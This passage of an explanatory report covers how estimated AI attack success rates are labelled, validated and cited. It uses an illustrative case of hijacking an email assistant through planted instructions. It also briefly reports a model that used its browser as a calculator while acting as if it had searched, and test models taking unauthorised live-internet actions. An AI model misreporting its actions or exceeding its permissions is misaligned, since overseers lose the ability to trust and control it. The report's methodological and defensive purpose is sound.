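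NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3, February 2026), a companion report, deals with assumptions more directly. It explains that evaluators often report one accuracy figure without saying whether it estimates "benchmark accuracy", which is how well a model does on the exact questions in the test, or "generalized accuracy", which is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions.

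The same distinction applies to attacks. Suppose testers try 60 hijacking goals on the email assistant many times each, and 30 succeed every time while 30 never do. The success rate on those 60 goals is 50%, with practically no uncertainty, because another round of tests would give the same result. But if the 60 are a random sample of the goals an attacker might have, the 95% interval for the success rate across all such goals runs from about 38% to 62%. An author who reports only "50%" hasn't said whether the figure is meant to describe the 60 tested goals or all the goals an attacker might have.

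NIST also demonstrates a method called a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates the ability of each AI model and the difficulty of each question together. In its simplest form,

log-odds of a correct answer = ability of the model − difficulty of the question

where the difficulties follow a bell curve. NIST applied the method to 22 models on three benchmarks. In a comparison on one of them, a set of hard science questions, it gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy to simpler methods but with narrower intervals. The extra precision depends on extra assumptions, such as the shape of that curve, which evaluators can partly check against the data.

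The method can also separate differences in difficulty between questions from variation in the answers to a single question, both of which an average hides. A group of models averaged about 83% on both a set of word problems about tables and a set of logic questions. On the word problems, the models answered any one question fairly consistently, but some questions were much harder than others. On the logic questions, difficulty varied less and answers to the same question varied more. For attacks, separating the two kinds of variation would help an evaluator predict how fast the success rate climbs with repeated tries, which depends on how much the goals differ in difficulty.

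NIST recommends that evaluators choose an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions. Doing so would improve many measured and extrapolated figures, but it can't provide the uncertainty of a figure that isn't based on test results. NIST's latest draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for comment until 22 February 2027, doesn't solve this problem either, because it covers how much AI improves what people can do, not how often attacks on AI succeed.

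### Declaring and defending assumptions

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that developers should justify their assumptions as well as disclose them. They argue that company safety plans rely on an often unstated inference that a model is unlikely to be dangerous in the world if evaluators can't get it to do a harmful task in a test. For an existing model, they identify three assumptions behind this inference: the evaluators have thought of every relevant way to cause harm, any model that could cause the real harm can also do the test task, and the evaluators have drawn out the model's full abilities.

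All three have counterparts in a test of the email assistant. Say 60 hijacking attempts fail in a simulated inbox. To conclude that the assistant is safe, its owner has to assume that the testers covered other routes, such as shared documents, that an attack which fails in the simulation would also fail in a real inbox, and that the testers were as skilled and persistent as a real attacker. The conclusion about safety is therefore partly an estimate, even though the result of 0 out of 60 was measured.

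Forecasts about future models need more assumptions, and Barnett and Thiergart list seven. One is that warning signs appear well before the dangerous capability, so that evaluators have time to notice them. Another is that the forecasts are accurate. A good track record might show this, but none existed when they wrote. They think enough work could justify some of the assumptions about misuse by people, but that several about AI systems acting on their own could not be justified at the time.

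One proposal is that regulators should require developers to publish their assumptions and justify each one, except where publication would be dangerous, and that outside experts should review the justifications. Under this proposal, nobody should draw conclusions beyond the specific tests without adequate justification. For example, an analyst who measured a 15% success rate for one message could not infer a rate of about 80% for ten messages without justifying the assumption that the attempts are independent.

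Barnett and Thiergart would also halt development if the tests reveal unacceptable danger or the justifications are inadequate, which is a much bigger step than disclosure. They believe that some of the assumptions can't yet be justified, so a strict regulator would have to stop work on high-risk systems whatever the tests showed. Readers who reject that conclusion can still accept the case for declaring assumptions, which takes little effort. The weak point is the review, because a developer can easily write that its testers tried hard enough, and an outsider would find that difficult to check.

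### Rules with legal force

The EU has come closest to separating evidence that comes from testing a model from evidence that doesn't. The Safety and Security chapter of its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is for developers of the most capable models. Signing is voluntary, but developers who sign can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must gather "model-independent information", which doesn't come from testing the model, such as literature reviews, records of past incidents, forecasts and expert interviews. They must also run model evaluations, and they then use both kinds of evidence to estimate how likely and how severe a harm would be.

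The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that the evaluations must demonstrate internal validity (the result is not an accident of the test's design), external validity (it holds in real conditions) and reproducibility (others can obtain it again). The risk estimate can take many forms, including a word such as "moderate", a position on a grid of likelihood and severity, or a range of probabilities. Signatories must use state-of-the-art methods to produce the estimate, but they don't have to state how much of it came from tests.

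Signatories to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice send the AI Office a report with their risk estimates, the reasons for them, their assumptions about how people will use the model, and an account of how they ran and scored each evaluation. A regulator could probably tell from this report whether a percentage was measured or hypothetical. The public may see much less, because signatories have to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The summary could therefore include an untested percentage without the clear explanation given in the full report.

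California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, prohibits developers of frontier models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from large developers.

SB 53 doesn't mention estimates or labels, so whether it covers an unlabelled estimate is open to interpretation. It would not cover the 6% for the email assistant, because the law defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It would more plausibly apply if a large developer announced that attackers get past its safeguards against biological weapons less than 1% of the time, when an analyst had worked out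 the figure from a diagram. Most readers would assume the figure came from a test, and the difference could well be material. The developer might reply that it believed the estimate and had good reasons for it. A dated record of the analysis would support that defence even if the announcement had no label, so the law gives developers more reason to document their estimates than to label them.

### The requirements compared

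| Document | Must the author say whether there was a test? | What must accompany an estimate? | Where it is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM (voluntary) | Not directly, but the author must describe the test and, for full marks, give the number of runs | For a forecast, an explanation and a rough date for reaching a risk threshold | Ranges for forecasts; attack success rates |
| Evaluation Cards (voluntary) | No; the system assumes a run | Nothing specific | Figures without a run |
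| ISED's minimum list (voluntary) | Not directly, but the author must describe the method | Limitations and uncertainty, as for any result | Uncertainty when there is no sample |
| NIST AI 800-3 (voluntary) | No; the methods need test results | The statistical model and its assumptions | Estimates from design or judgement |
| *Declare and Justify* (proposal) | No | A list of assumptions, with a defence of each | How to word or label a figure |
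| EU Code (voluntary to sign) | Partly; the developer must describe its evaluations to the regulator | Reasons, and assumptions about how people will use the model | Labels beside published figures |
| California's SB 53 (law) | No, unless the omission is materially misleading | Nothing specific | Risks below the catastrophic threshold |

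## Testing an estimate against measurement

An analyst could meet all of these requirements and still publish a badly wrong figure. To validate an estimate, somebody has to compare it with a later measurement of the same target quantity. For the email assistant, that means carrying out the attack the analyst only reasoned about and seeing how close its success rate is to 6%.

### The procedure

1. Fix the target quantity, including the system version, the attempt budget and the definition of success.
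2. Register the estimate and its range, along with the plan for the test and the analysis.
3. Choose a sample size large enough to show whether the estimate is wrong.
4. Run the test on the registered version and save every output.
5. Correct the measured rate for the judge's mistakes.
6. Compare the corrected rate with the estimate, using measures of accuracy chosen in advance.
7. Publish the outcome, whether or not the estimate did well.

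A mistake at the first step makes the later steps pointless. If the 6% estimate is for one email but the testers allow ten per goal, they might measure 46% even though the estimate was right. The last step matters because an analyst who tests ten estimates and publishes only the three most accurate will look far more skilled than they are.

A small sample can show an effect in the wrong direction. In a pilot for *Visible Reasoning and Indirect Prompt-Injection Monitorability Across English, Tamil, and Tanglish* (2026), planted instructions succeeded in 5 of 12 cases when a model answered directly and in 1 of 11 when it reasoned visibly first. The pilot alone might have led readers to conclude that visible reasoning protects the model, but in the follow-up the instructions succeeded in 2 of 12 cases with direct answers and 3 of 12 with visible reasoning.

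The sample size also has to allow for the judge. If q is the rate the judge will probably report and m is the margin of error the owner wants on the corrected rate, the number of attempts needed is roughly

n = 1.96² × q(1 − q) / (m × (sensitivity − false-positive rate))²

Suppose the true rate for the email assistant is 6%. With a perfect judge, 200 attempts give a margin of about 3.3 percentage points either way. With a judge that has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, the measured rate would be about 10%, and the margin on the corrected rate would grow to 4.9 points. Reducing that margin to 3.3 points would take about 450 attempts, so improving the judge may take less work than running more attacks.

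### Preregistration

Preregistration means recording a prediction and the plan for testing it, with a date, before seeing any results. It guards against HARKing ("hypothesising after the results are known"). Suppose the email assistant's owner runs the test, notices that attacks sent at night succeeded more often, and then writes a report that presents this as the original hypothesis. The report would appear to confirm the hypothesis using the same data the owner drew it from. If the owner looked at 20 irrelevant features of the emails, each with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, there would be a 64% chance that at least one looked significant, and a reader shown only that one couldn't know about the other 19.

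Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that selective reporting is a worse problem in AI research because experiments are so cheap to rerun. Another run with an AI agent takes seconds and costs pennies, while the time and money needed to recruit more human participants limit how many versions of an experiment a psychologist can try. Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to shift towards a number they have just seen. The versions differed in details such as the model, the prompt and the treatment of outliers. Some showed strong anchoring, some none, and some the reverse, so a researcher could have reported any of these results.

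Vaccaro's template asks researchers to register the exact model version, the settings, the full prompts, the rules for retries and unusable responses, and the judge's prompt and version. They also have to disclose their pilot work. Trying fifteen prompts before settling on one is legitimate, but readers should know about it, since the researcher may have picked that prompt because it gave the expected result. Researchers can still explore the data afterwards if they label those findings as exploratory.

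A registered plan is only useful if nobody can quietly change it. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes locking the predictions, pass criteria, prompts and judging scripts in a single file before generating any data. If the researchers later find a flaw, they leave that file as it is. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a protocol registered on 25 March 2026 for models that did not exist yet. The researchers then ran it on six models released later, so nobody could have tried out the analysis on those models first. An analyst could do the same by registering an estimate for the next version of the email assistant.

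*When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of ways to detect planted instructions, lists its departures from its registered plan. The plan included measuring how an agent's behaviour changed after exposure to an attack, but this proved impossible because the test replayed recorded actions and didn't let the agent choose its own. The study reports a substitute analysis as post hoc.

### A registered forecast and its results

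Registered forecasts of attack success rates seem to be rare, but OpenAI has tested similar forecasts of misbehaviour in ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, then checked the forecasts against real ChatGPT traffic. They took conversations between users and an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply. A language model graded the replies, and the share it flagged for each kind of misbehaviour became the forecast. After the release, the same grader assessed about 700,000 replies from real use.

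These are some of the results, per 100,000 replies:

| Kind of content | Previous model, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Williams and colleagues had registered three hypotheses. The first was that their forecasts would beat the assumption that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. This hypothesis failed. The forecasts were better in 11 of the 20 categories, but their average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66).

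The second hypothesis was that the forecasts would beat ones based on OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. They did so in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues rightly decline to call this a confirmation. They registered their first forecasts on 6 March, before the release, then improved their method and registered new ones on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they found and corrected two errors in the figures for comparison. Because they kept a dated record, readers can see not only the final p-value of 0.047 but also the 0.13 for the March forecasts and the 0.006 for the April forecasts before the corrections.

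The third hypothesis was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies. An audit found none, but this result depends on the assumption that the audit would catch anything that appeared at least ten times among the 700,000 replies. The evidence for that assumption is weak because it comes mainly from one fairly common behaviour that the method detected in hindsight.

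That behaviour, "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, also had the worst forecast. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and observed 35.2, which is 21 times as many. Under the registered scoring rule, the forecasts did worse overall than an assumption of no change. The penalty for this one error was about as large as that whole gap, so it may be why the first hypothesis failed.

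The team traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. A smaller part came from changes in what users asked. The two kinds of error sometimes partly cancelled each other, so a forecast could be accurate overall even when both of its components were wrong.

The method beat the assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half. This is encouraging, but nobody knows before a release which rates will change. The same grader produced both the forecasts and the outcomes, so the comparison shows how well the simulation matched real use but can't reveal mistakes the grader made in both.

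### Measures of accuracy

The simplest measure is the absolute error, the difference in percentage points between the estimate and the measured rate. It works well for mid-range rates but badly for rare events. The calculator-hacking forecast, for example, was off by only 0.03 percentage points but by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues calculate this factor for such cases by dividing the larger rate by the smaller.

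The usual measure for stated ranges is coverage, the share of ranges that contain the measured value. An analyst's 90% ranges should contain it about nine times in ten. One result provides little evidence about coverage, but ten can provide a lot. If each range had a 90% chance of containing the measured value, six or fewer out of ten would contain it only about 1% of the time.

Judging ranges by coverage alone rewards vagueness. A range of 0% to 100% always contains the true success rate, but it doesn't help the email assistant's owner decide whether to launch. The interval score adds a penalty for misses to the width of the range, and a lower score is better. For a 90% range, the penalty is 20 times the distance by which the result falls outside. Suppose the measured rate is 8%. The analyst's range of 1.5% to 19% scores 17.5, the wider version of 0.6% to 30% scores 29.4, and 0% to 100%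 scores 100. A range of 5% to 7% scores 2 for its width and 20 for missing by one point, or 22 in total. This is worse than the score for 1.5% to 19%, but much better than the score for 0% to 100%.

The Brier score is for probabilities of events that either happen or don't, such as whether an attacker will reach a particular goal within ten tries. If pᵢ is the stated probability of event i, and oᵢ is 1 if it happens and 0 if not, the score for n forecasts is

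Brier score = [(p₁ − o₁)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²] / n

A Brier score of zero is perfect, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The score is hard to interpret on its own when events are rare. If 4% of the events happen, someone who answers 4% every time scores about 0.04 without distinguishing the events that happen from those that don't. A report therefore needs to give the score of such a constant forecast alongside any Brier score.

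Rank agreement measures whether an estimate puts attacks or systems in the right order, which may be all an evaluator needs to decide what to test first. A common measure, Spearman's correlation, is 1 when the two orders match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Two orders can agree well overall and still differ on which item comes first. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, trained 150 small models and measured how often each one failed to refuse the same prompts. Between models trained on the same data but with different random seeds in initial training, the rates for individual prompts had an ordinary (not rank) correlation of 0.81. Yet the best of 91 attack templates on one model was also the best on the other in only 27% of pairs.

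Choosing the wrong prompt as the best may make little difference. The most successful 10% of prompts on one model worked 93% as often on another model trained from a different seed.

### The email assistant's result

The email assistant's owner can now test the estimate, again with illustrative numbers. The owner can run only 200 attempts, fewer than the 300 in the label, and registers that change along with the estimate. Because the assistant might paraphrase the private document, a language model judges whether the document's contents reached an outside address. It marks 24 attempts as successes, a rate of 12%, with a 95% interval of about 8% to 17%.

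At this point the 6% looks wrong, since it is half the measured rate and outside the interval. But the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, and the correction gives

(0.12 − 0.05) / (0.9 − 0.05) = 0.082

or about 8%. Applying the same correction to the ends of the interval gives a range of roughly 4% to 14%, if the owner knows the judge's error rates exactly. If those rates came from checking the judge on 100 real successes and 100 real failures, the range would be about 1% to 15%. The estimate is now within the range and off by about 2 percentage points, which is a good result for an analyst who never ran the system.

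The owner then tests each step separately, counting only the attacks that passed the previous step. This needs extra runs, because only about 27 of the original 200 attacks would have reached the safeguards.

| Step | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant retrieves the planted text | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| The model follows it | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| No safeguard blocks the resulting email | 0.4 | 0.6 |
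| All three | 6% | 8.1% |

None of the three predictions was close. The analyst underestimated retrieval by a factor of 1.8 and the chance of passing the safeguards by a factor of 1.5, but overestimated how often the model would follow the text by a factor of 2. These errors mostly cancelled in the product, so the total did not reveal them. Checking rank agreement would not have revealed them either, because the analyst ranked the three steps correctly. The only warning was that the measured retrieval rate, 0.9, fell outside the analyst's range of 0.3 to 0.8. The owner could notice this only because the analyst had recorded a range for each step as well as for the total.

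The cancellation is harmless if the owner only wants to know the current risk. It becomes costly when the owner tries to reduce that risk. Suppose the budget allows one improvement, either a model that follows planted text only 10% of the time or a mail filter that lets only 20% of the resulting emails through. If the other steps stay the same, the results would be:

| Choice | Success rate from predicted steps | Success rate from measured steps |
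|---|---|---|
| No change | 6% | 8.1% |
| Better model | 2% | 5.4% |
| Better filter | 3% | 2.7% |

If an owner trusted the predictions for individual steps because the predicted total had passed its test, they would buy the better model and expect a success rate of 2%. The real rate would be 5.4%, twice the rate with the filter. Testing the total does not validate the predictions for each step, so anyone who plans to change one part of a system should measure that part first.

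### How EPSS is scored

Ordinary software security already has a forecasting system that people regularly check against events, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS). It is run by a group at FIRST, the organisation behind CVSS, and publishes a daily probability for each publicly listed software flaw that someone will be seen trying to exploit it within the next 30 days. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023) tested the third version in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*. They trained it on data up to the end of October 2022, had it score every known flaw as of 1 December, and compared the scores with the exploitation that sensor networks recorded over the next 30 days.

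They report two main measures. Efficiency is the share of flaws above a chosen score that attackers targeted, and coverage (in a different sense from the coverage of ranges) is the share of targeted flaws that were above that score. A company that fixed every flaw with an EPSS probability of at least 36% would have fixed 3.5% of all flaws, with an efficiency of 78.5% and a coverage of 67.8%. A company that instead fixed every flaw with a CVSS severity of at least 9.7 would have fixed nearly four times as many, with an efficiency of 6.5% and a coverage of 32.3%.

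Jacobs and colleagues also report a Brier score of 0.0162, which they call "objectively very low". The low score partly reflects how few flaws attackers targeted that month. The share was about 4%, so a constant forecast of 4% would have scored about 0.04. EPSS's error was roughly 60% lower than that, a substantial improvement. Their calibration plot is better evidence that the probabilities can be taken literally, because flaws with a given score were exploited about as often as the score implied.

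The current version of EPSS, version 5, came out on 15 June 2026. Empirical Security, which helps to build EPSS, reports in *EPSS V5 Is Here* that version 5 scored 0.633 on data from May, compared with 0.514 for version 4. A perfect model would score 1, and random guessing would score about 0.025.

Outside checks of EPSS version 4 show more mixed results. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, used archived scores to select the top 5% of flaws 30 days after publication, then counted how many of the selected flaws later entered the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. For flaws published from mid-March to December 2025, EPSS caught 16 of the 40 that entered the catalogue and CVSS caught 5. Random selection would have caught about 2. For early 2026, EPSS caught 3 of 11 and CVSS caught 4, but so many flaws shared the same CVSS score that a different way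 of breaking ties could have reversed the order. The test is also somewhat unfair to EPSS, which forecasts exploitation attempts within 30 days, while Martinuz and Ceravolo counted catalogue entries over 180 days.

*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) found that fewer than 20% of the flaws in the government catalogue had ever had an EPSS probability above 50% before they were listed, and 22% had no score at all by then. Waiting for a high score would therefore miss most of them, but the probabilities could still be accurate. If 1,000 flaws each have a 5% chance of exploitation, about 50 will be exploited, all of them with low scores.

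A well-tested forecast may not hold in a new situation. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) examines what happened after Anthropic's Project Glasswing led companies to disclose more flaws. The number of attacks expected from EPSS scores rose with the disclosures, but the number of observed exploitations did not. According to the study, early scores depend largely on features such as the type of flaw and whether attack code exists, so they partly measure how dangerous a flaw looks. The study followed flaws for at most three months, so some attacks may have come later.

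### What AI security lacks

An AI version of EPSS would need a shared list of things to forecast. In EPSS, each software flaw has a public identifier that every data source can use. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) notes that AI has no widely accepted standard for categorising its weaknesses, and researchers use dozens of names for a single attack. AI targets also change more. A software flaw stays the same until someone patches it, but Chang and colleagues' results suggest that even retraining a model on the same data can change which attack works best.

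The bigger gap is the lack of data on observed outcomes. EPSS is trained on 6.4 million observations of exploitation, which security companies' sensors recorded over six and a half years. These sensors recognise known attack patterns in network traffic and miss attacks for which nobody has written a pattern. An attack on the email assistant would be even harder to recognise because it is ordinary text in an ordinary message, and the evidence of whether it worked would be in private logs. EPSS shows one way to share such evidence, since its partners contribute proprietary data and only the resulting scores are public.

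EPSS also counts any recorded attempt as exploitation, even if it failed. A direct equivalent for AI would therefore forecast which attacks people will try. Forecasting how often those attacks succeed would require records of both successful and failed attempts.

### When nobody can run the full test

Some tests are too dangerous to run as planned. Besides the AISI exercise in which agents acted against real organisations, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) cites an Anthropic report on unreleased models that took unauthorised actions on the live internet during tests. The models' safeguards were deliberately off, and the test environment was either misconfigured or intentionally connected to the internet.

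One alternative is to test single steps. The owner of the email assistant could show the model planted text with the send function disconnected, then run harmless emails through the outgoing filter. But parts can behave differently once combined. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested six safeguards on an old open model. When they attacked each safeguard separately, 47% of the harmful requests got past every one of them. When they attacked all six working together, 57% got through. With a seventh safeguard added, the system was expected to wrongly refuse 60% of a set of harmless requests, based on the separate tests, but it refused 83%. Some of the safeguards changed the text or instructions that the others received, so the assembled system was less safe and less useful than the separate tests had suggested.

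Another option is to keep the whole system but replace anything that could cause harm. For example, a dummy document containing a unique phrase can replace the private one, and a simulated inbox can replace a real one. Williams and colleagues did this for coding agents by using a language model to generate responses in place of the real tools. They then asked another model to tell real sessions from simulated ones. At first, it mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, after they gave the simulator a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. That is good evidence of realism, but a simulation that passes this test could still lack whatever triggers a rare failure.

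An outside researcher with no access to OpenAI's logs could also have made a rough but useful forecast from public data. When Williams and colleagues repeated their ChatGPT forecasts using a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

If someone else holds the necessary data or facilities, the analyst can register the estimate and ask them to run the comparison. NIST's *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2025) proposes a metric for how likely it is that attackers have already exploited a software flaw, and explains that NIST needs industry's help to measure how well the metric performs. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Introduces New Metric to Measure Likelihood of Vulnerability Exploits* reports that NIST acknowledged the metric's margin of error was unknown when it published it.

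Until someone runs the full test, the label should remain and specify exactly what has been tested. If the email assistant's owner had measured only the three steps, the reported result would be "about 8%, extrapolated from tests of single steps; the whole attack is untested". If the owner had run the whole attack with a dummy document, it would be "about 8%, measured in a simulated inbox".

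## How untested figures come to be cited as findings

A figure usually loses its "hypothetical" label in small steps, and this can happen without anyone lying. Suppose the analyst studying the email assistant thinks that hijacking it would be possible but hard. The owner wants a number for a planning document, so the analyst multiplies three values chosen by judgment and gets the illustrative 6%. The analyst explains this over two pages in the body of the report, shortens it to "our analysis suggests" in the introduction, and writes only "6% of attacks succeed" in the summary. Another researcher then cites the summary and puts the 6% in a table beside rates from real tests. A reader of that table would have to go back through two documents to learn that nobody ran the assistant.

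Turning an opinion into a number is probably the most harmful step. "Possible but hard" is clearly an opinion, and people who repeat it tend to mention whose it is, but a percentage looks the same whether it was measured in a test or estimated in a spreadsheet.

Machine learning had this problem before anyone was measuring attacks on chatbots. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt complained that papers often fail to separate explanation from speculation. In one of their examples, the 2015 paper that introduced batch normalization, a technique that makes neural networks easier to train, Ioffe and Szegedy attributed its success to a reduction in what they called internal covariate shift, but did not define the term precisely enough for anyone to test the claim. Other researchers repeated the explanation as common knowledge, although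 later work suggested that it might be wrong. Lipton and Steinhardt still saw a place for speculation, and praised a paper on another technique, dropout, for keeping its looser ideas in a section marked as motivation.

### The claim that AI drives 80% of ransomware

In one recent case, the wording can be traced from the original paper to the headlines. The case concerns criminals who use AI rather than attacks on AI systems, but an untested attack success rate could come to be cited as a finding in the same way. In an April 2025 working paper, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race: When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven*, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues studied ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Two of the four researchers worked at MIT Sloan, the university's business school, and two at the company Safe Security.

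The paper reports 2,811 ransomware events and attributes 2,272 of them, or 80.83%, to groups that it describes as using AI. To conclude that AI drove those attacks, a reader has to assume that the groups used AI and that they used it every time. The paper reports no check of whether any particular attack involved AI.

The total is also odd. A later table in the paper lists yearly events for ten groups, and eight of them make up the 2,272:

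| Group | 2023 | 2024 | Counted in the 2,272 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 1,151 | 815 | Yes |
| RansomHub | 117 | 548 | Yes |
| Play | 344 | 340 | No |
| Akira | 250 | 314 | Yes |
| Medusa | 145 | 199 | No |
| BlackBasta | 223 | 189 | Yes |
| ALPHV (BlackCat) | 346 | 155 | Yes |
| Cactus | 102 | 93 | Yes |
| DragonForce | 39 | 84 | Yes |
| Funksec | 34 | 74 | Yes |
| Sum | 2,751 | 2,811 | |

The ten groups' events in 2024 add up to exactly 2,811, which the paper gives as its total of recorded ransomware events. The 80.83% therefore seems to be eight groups' share of the attacks by the ten selected groups, in which case it would not measure attacks by anyone else. The heading above the table describes all ten groups as associated with AI, which would make the share 100%.

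The same calculation for 2023 gives 2,262 out of 2,751, or 82%. So the share fell slightly in 2024, although the paper describes a surge in AI-driven attacks. But the method could not have detected a surge, because it counts a group as an AI user in both years, whatever it did in either.

The evidence about the groups is thin too. The paper cites one source for each of the eight, and only two of them mention AI in their titles. One is a security company's analysis of Funksec, which accounts for 74 events, or 2.6% of the total. The other describes Akira as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", which doesn't show that Akira was using AI in 2024. The sources for four of the remaining groups are pages from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* (Gooding, 2025) reports that none of the CISA advisories mention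 AI.

#### How the wording changed

The claim had already become stronger within the paper. In the body, Siegel and colleagues wrote that 80.83% of events "were attributed to threat actors utilizing AI". In the executive summary, they wrote that "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks", without mentioning threat actors or attribution.

A month later, a co-director of the same MIT programme told a conference that 80% of ransomware attacks were now AI-driven. The conference summary, *AI and Cybersecurity* by Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, links to the working paper but gives no method for the figure. MIT Sloan's website then ran an article headlined "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence", according to Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*.

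The trade press went a little further each time. TechRadar's *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI* inverted the figure and predicted that the remaining 20% would shrink. Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, said the statistic "isn't theoretical" because it came from real-world data. The attacks were real, but the use of AI in them was inferred. Security Boulevard's *Artificial Intelligence Used in 80% of Ransomware Attacks* (2025) said that criminals "used AI 80.8% of the time in their attacks", which suggests that someone had examined each attack for AI use.

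Most of these writers' sentences fairly paraphrase the paper's title or summary. A journalist on a deadline would have had to add up the figures in a table on page 17 to notice the problem.

#### The criticism and the withdrawal

Specialists who follow ransomware groups quickly disputed the claim once it reached them. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous" and said it described almost every major group as using AI without giving evidence that they did. He monitors many of these groups and said the description was also untrue. He added that the paper treats Emotet, malware that had been gone for years, as AI-driven. The paper's wording is slightly weaker, since it refers to Emotet's "AI-like features", but the passage appears under a heading about AI-powered ransomware. Marcus Hutchins, another well-known researcher, objected that a group seemed to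 count if it used AI for anything, and that the paper never explained how it had established even that.

Outsiders can't easily check either what Beaumont and Hutchins have seen or the paper's list of groups. But the criticism doesn't depend on proof that the groups avoid AI, because the paper made the claim and gives too little evidence for anyone to test it.

By 31 October 2025, MIT had taken the paper offline. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) reports that it was replaced by a note that the paper was being updated after recent reviews. Siegel replied that its main points were that the use of AI in ransomware is increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies can prepare now. The second point is hard to reconcile with the paper's own measurement, given to two decimal places. MIT Sloan's article, now titled *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*,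 no longer mentions the paper and has an editor's note about the change. No revised version of the paper seems to have appeared.

### arXiv's penalty for unchecked output

The ransomware claim began with a human inference, but a language model can also produce numbers that nobody meant as results. arXiv, the main site where researchers post papers before peer review, now penalises one form of this. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced that authors will face a one-year ban if their paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a language model's output. After the ban, arXiv will accept their papers only once a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted them.

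404 Media quotes his examples, which include invented references and leftover comments from the model, such as a note that "the data in this table is illustrative" and that the author should fill in the real numbers. The principle is that if authors left such things in, readers can't trust anything else in the paper.

Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, described a somewhat milder penalty to CERN Courier (2026). Only some suspended authors will have to go through peer review first, and the requirement typically ends after three papers. Co-authors share the responsibility if they agreed to be listed. arXiv already had broad rules on content and scholarly standards, and it introduced the penalty to apply them consistently to AI-generated text.

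A note beside the numbers in the example table correctly labeled them as placeholders. An author who doesn't read the paper and leaves such a note in risks an arXiv ban, but readers at least have a warning. If the author deletes the note and keeps the numbers, readers can't tell the table from a real one, and arXiv no longer has the evidence it needs for a ban.

Critics have focused on a different problem, the workload. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Times Higher Education in *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) that arXiv's staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals. If they pursue only a few, he argued, authors will have little reason to change. Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin welcomed the ban because, in her view, research has plenty of rules but few ways to enforce them.

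The numbers support Richardson. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao et al., 2026) estimates that papers posted on arXiv in August 2025 contained 3,353 references to nonexistent works. These were spread thinly over many papers. If each affected paper had five on average (an illustrative number), arXiv would have had about 670 cases to judge from that month alone. Monthly submissions have grown since, reaching about 42,000 in October 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

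Better detection would reduce the work. arXiv already takes complaints from readers and uses an algorithm to flag suspect papers, but Sigurðsson warns that such tools take effort to test and soon go out of date as AI tools change and people adapt. Even perfect detection of leftover text would miss the deleted note and any figure that a person worked out on paper and presented as a finding.

Researchers who openly use invented numbers to show how a formula works should be safe under the rule, because it targets output that nobody checked. They would still be wise to write the caption in their own words and name the calculation the numbers illustrate, so that a moderator doesn't mistake the caption for a leftover comment.

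### Write-ups by AI agents

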